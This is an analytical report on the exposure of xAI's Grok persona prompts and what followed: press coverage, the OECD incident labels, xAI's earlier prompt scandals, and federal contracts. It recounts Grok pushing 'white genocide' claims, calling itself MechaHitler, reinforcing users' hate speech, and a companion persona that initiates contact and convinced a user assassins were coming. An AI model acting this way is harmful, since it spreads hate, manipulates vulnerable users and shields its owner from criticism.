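xAI's position is that adults should be able to choose. Its May 2025 FAQ compares personas to other choices of tone, such as asking for a wizard or a "funny uncle who juggles at the dinner table", and says that people should be free to use Grok as they like within the law, its guardrails and the limits of harm to themselves or others. The company has sold Grok this way from the start. At the original launch it promised to answer "spicy questions" that most other systems reject, as The Conversation's *Grok is Elon Musk's new sassy, foul-mouthed AI* reported. Digital Watch's *Musk plans edgier version of Grok* presents Unhinged Mode as part of the same effort to build an assistant that doesn't censor itself.

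This is a good defence of the comedian. Many adults enjoy filthy jokes, the mode carries an 18+ label, and xAI said in advance that it would be offensive. A person who selects "Unhinged" and gets sworn at got what they asked for. The defence doesn't cover a colleague who never agreed to be roasted, but that is mainly the fault of whoever asked Grok to do it.

Adults may also reasonably want a romantic character, as they may want a romance novel, and a lonely person may get real comfort from one. But xAI's assurance that "You direct the interaction" is hard to reconcile with a prompt that instructs Ani to initiate, and with notifications that arrive after the user has left. Leaving the choice to adults also requires a way to tell who is an adult, which the Grok website lacked.

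Wanting a less restricted assistant is a good reason to make the doctor persona frank. Someone who asks about a drug interaction or an embarrassing symptom is often better off with a direct answer than a refusal. xAI could have told the model both to answer directly and to say when it was unsure.

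## The reaction and what xAI did

Most of the reaction came from journalists and trade writers, who criticised the exposed prompts for several days. No regulator or legislator seems to have responded to them publicly.

### What the press made of the prompts

Joseph Cox made the broadest argument, writing in 404 Media that the exposure gave "some insight" into Grok's design and into "how its creators see the world". The prompts are plainly evidence of the design, but they are weaker evidence of anyone's beliefs, since a company can write a character whose opinions it doesn't share.

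Social Media Today, a business site, considered the prompts a big commercial gamble because xAI had spent billions on data centres and needed subscriptions, sales of access to its models and government contracts to earn the money back. Its writer wasn't much surprised by the prompts, given what Musk himself posts on X.

MediaPost suggested that Musk was probably trying to shock consumers into adopting a technology he had paid heavily to develop. It cited a forecast by the investment firm ARK Invest that AI companions would bring in $150 billion a year by 2030, five times the current figure. Both sites could be right, because a character that attracts subscribers may also put off a government department. MediaPost also reported that experts feared for children, teenagers and the loneliest customers, whom no regulation protected. It didn't name the experts. Their worry was about AI companions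 in general and didn't depend on the exposed file, as Ani had already been on sale for a month.

The Telegraph covered the story for general readers in Britain, focusing on the conspiracist persona. The OECD's incident monitor collected 13 articles about the prompts, dated 18 to 21 August, from outlets including TechCrunch and the Chinese portal Sina. The monitor stops collecting articles about an event after four days, so its list can't show how quickly interest faded.

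There is better evidence that the story didn't spread widely. On 28 August, ten days after Cox's article, the consumer group Public Citizen (2025) and 31 other organisations wrote to the White House budget office, asking it to bar Grok from federal agencies. They listed its "white genocide" claims, Holocaust scepticism, climate denial, racist answers, sexual images made without consent and the "MechaHitler" posts, but not the personas. This is surprising, because they argued that federal rules require "truth-seeking" models, and the conspiracist's prompt would have supported their argument. They may have drafted the letter before Cox's article appeared, since the newest press reports in its footnotes date from 22 July.

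*I Want Everything Completely Uncensored* (Novak, 2026), a Gizmodo article from July 2026, opened with a list of Grok scandals that also left out the prompts. Novak had obtained consumer complaints about Grok from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. The complaint in the headline came from someone who wanted fewer restrictions.

### Incident or hazard

The OECD's monitor put conflicting labels on the coverage. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an "incident" as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A "hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. For example, a chatbot advising a diabetic to stop taking insulin is a hazard, which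 becomes an incident if he follows the advice and falls ill.

OpenAI's language model GPT-4o classifies each article, and the event takes the most common label among its articles. Of the 13 articles about the persona prompts, GPT-4o classified seven as incidents, including those from TechCrunch and The Telegraph, and six as hazards, including those from 404 Media, Social Media Today and MediaPost, so the event's overall label is "incident".

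The monitor had also put five unrelated articles in the same group, three of them about the leaked user chats, and four of the five counted as incidents. Among the articles on the prompts alone, the majority was so narrow that changing one label would have reversed the result.

The labels depend on whether harm had already happened, and the machine-written notes cite some odd examples of that harm. The note on an article in Cryptopolitan cites Grok's antisemitic posts and the suspension of its account, and the notes on two of the Sina articles cite Holocaust denial. For an article in DQ, the harm includes damage to trust in AI from the leak itself. But the note on MediaPost's article treats the antisemitic posts only as background and labels the article a "hazard". The same earlier scandal could therefore lead to either label, depending on how much weight the model gave it.

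"Hazard" fits the exposure better than "incident". Grok's offensive posts on X came from its public account, which ran on different instructions, and none of the notes identifies a person harmed by one of the personas. Adam Hourican's case would come closer to an incident, because the Ani persona persuaded him that assassins were coming, but he began using it only that August and his story became public later. The OECD states that the monitor's contents don't represent its official views, so it would be wrong to say that it had ruled on the matter.

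### xAI's response

xAI and Musk are not known to have commented publicly on the exposed persona prompts or to have announced that the company removed or rewrote them.

xAI had been more forthcoming in three earlier disputes over Grok's instructions that year. In February, X users noticed a line in its system prompt telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a senior engineer at xAI, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", as Fortune (2025) reported. He said that xAI had reverted the change at once, that Musk had played no part in it, and that he was glad the company kept its prompts open.

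Babuschkin went further in another post, writing that xAI did not protect its system prompts because "users should be able to see what it is we're asking Grok to do". The post later disappeared from X, but Willison reproduced it in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. By Babuschkin's standard, users should already have been able to see the prompts exposed in August.

In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI didn't respond when 404 Media first asked it to explain. It then blamed an unauthorised edit to the system prompt and began publishing its system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Platformer found that the explanation lacked detail but was consistent with what outside computer scientists had already suspected.

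The "MechaHitler" episode followed in July. Musk announced on Friday 4 July that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". According to PolitiFact, the company added instructions that weekend to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. By Tuesday Grok was calling itself MechaHitler, a name from the video game Wolfenstein. NPR reported that Grok later described the name to users as "pure satire". xAI apologised and changed the prompt. In the technical explanation that Willison copied on 12 July, the company admitted that an instruction to match the tone of a post had led Grok to reinforce users' existing leanings, "including any hate speech" in the same thread.

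In all three cases xAI could point to something that had gone wrong, such as an employee's edit or a line with effects it hadn't foreseen. The August prompts, by contrast, described characters that xAI had chosen to build, and in most cases to sell, so there was no sudden change to reverse.

#### Whether xAI had published the persona prompts

The collection on GitHub probably never included the personas. xAI describes it as prompts for "our Grok chat assistant and the `@grok` bot on X". SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a summary from an outside software directory, lists instructions for the Grok 3 assistant, the bot on X, a search feature called DeepSearch and an X feature called "Grok Explain". Neither description mentions a companion or a voice mode personality. When SourcePulse took its snapshot, around May 2026, xAI hadn't changed the collection for about six months.

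The collection also had gaps in the products it did cover. xAI had blamed the "MechaHitler" posts partly on a line telling Grok to be blunt and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison searched the history of the published prompts and found that the line had never been there, even though it belonged to a prompt xAI was supposedly publishing. xAI was updating the collection by hand, and he advised the company to publish each new prompt automatically. In August, the collection contained nothing about the conspiracist.

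### What became of the personas

xAI kept offering the characters after press coverage faded. In its January 2026 assessment, Common Sense Media listed conspiracy, unhinged, argumentative, romantic, sexy and therapist modes among those available, along with the companions. It is unclear whether xAI had reworded the modes' instructions by then, or which of the modes it still offers in late 2026.

xAI did restrict a different part of Grok that month. Users had been asking the @grok account to undress people in photographs, at a rate of nearly 6,700 sexualised image requests an hour in early January. After governments and users protested, xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers, and on 15 January it restricted the account's ability to edit pictures of real people. Common Sense Media's testers still found it fairly easy to get such images from a free account. The company was evidently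 able to change Grok quickly when the pressure was strong enough, but that pressure concerned images. When Common Sense Media (2026) announced its findings on 27 January, it noted that xAI was under investigation over explicit images of women and children.

### Federal contracts

Several August articles mentioned American government business that xAI had lost before the prompts were exposed. 404 Media reported that a planned partnership had collapsed after the "MechaHitler" posts, and Social Media Today described xAI as out of contention for at least some deals. The Defense Department had nevertheless awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million in July, partly to develop AI agents that carry out tasks. Social Media Today wrote that the persona prompts were "unlikely to help" xAI win more government work.

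The exposed prompts did xAI no noticeable damage. On 25 September, little more than five weeks after Cox's article, the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, announced a government-wide agreement with xAI. According to Public Citizen's *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025), any agency could have Grok 4 and a faster version for 42 cents until March 2027, with xAI engineers to help install them. It was the longest such AI agreement the government had made.

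Critics continued to object, mainly to what Grok had said in public. On 10 September the Office of Senator Warren (2025) released her questions to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the $200 million contract. She complained of misinformation and antisemitic answers, and asked whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk while he worked for the government. At a Senate hearing that month, Senator Jacky Rosen put examples of Grok's antisemitism to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. He replied that they "obviously aren't truth seeking and accurate". An executive order requires models the government buys to be both. In its October letter, which doesn't mention the personas either, Public Citizen quoted Kratsios as proof that the purchase broke the administration's own rules.

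Government use of Grok then grew. In February 2026 the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) published a letter to Hegseth about his announcement that Grok would operate inside the Defense Department's network, alongside Google's AI. The letter cited Holocaust denial, racism and sexual deepfakes of children. In March the Office of Senator Warren (2026) pressed him for a copy of the department's agreement with xAI and details of the safeguards against leaks of classified data.

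By July 2026 the public still had no official account of how the government had vetted Grok. Public Citizen's *FOIA Request Seeks OMB Records on Grok AI's Use* (2026) asked the budget office for its completed reviews and said that, as far as the group knew, the office had released none. Federal buyers may have decided that the personas didn't matter for office work, or may never have considered them.

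### The FTC's inquiry into companions

One official inquiry did cover products like Ani. On 10 September 2025 the FTC (2025) authorised compulsory orders for information about AI companions. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025) reported that the agency sent them to seven companies, including xAI, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to learn how their chatbots affect children and teenagers.

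Nothing in the FTC's resolution or the accounts of the orders links the inquiry to the exposure of the prompts about three weeks earlier. Six other companies that were not part of the exposure also received orders. The inquiry was a study in which the FTC collected information from all seven companies, and it had not accused xAI of breaking the law.

The FTC's questions are still closely relevant to the exposed text. *FTC Issues Orders to Companies Providing AI Chatbots* (2025), a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, lists among them how each company makes money from users' engagement, tests for harm before and after release, and develops and approves characters. To answer the last question fully for Ani, xAI would have to explain how it came to approve a jealous, codependent girlfriend character.
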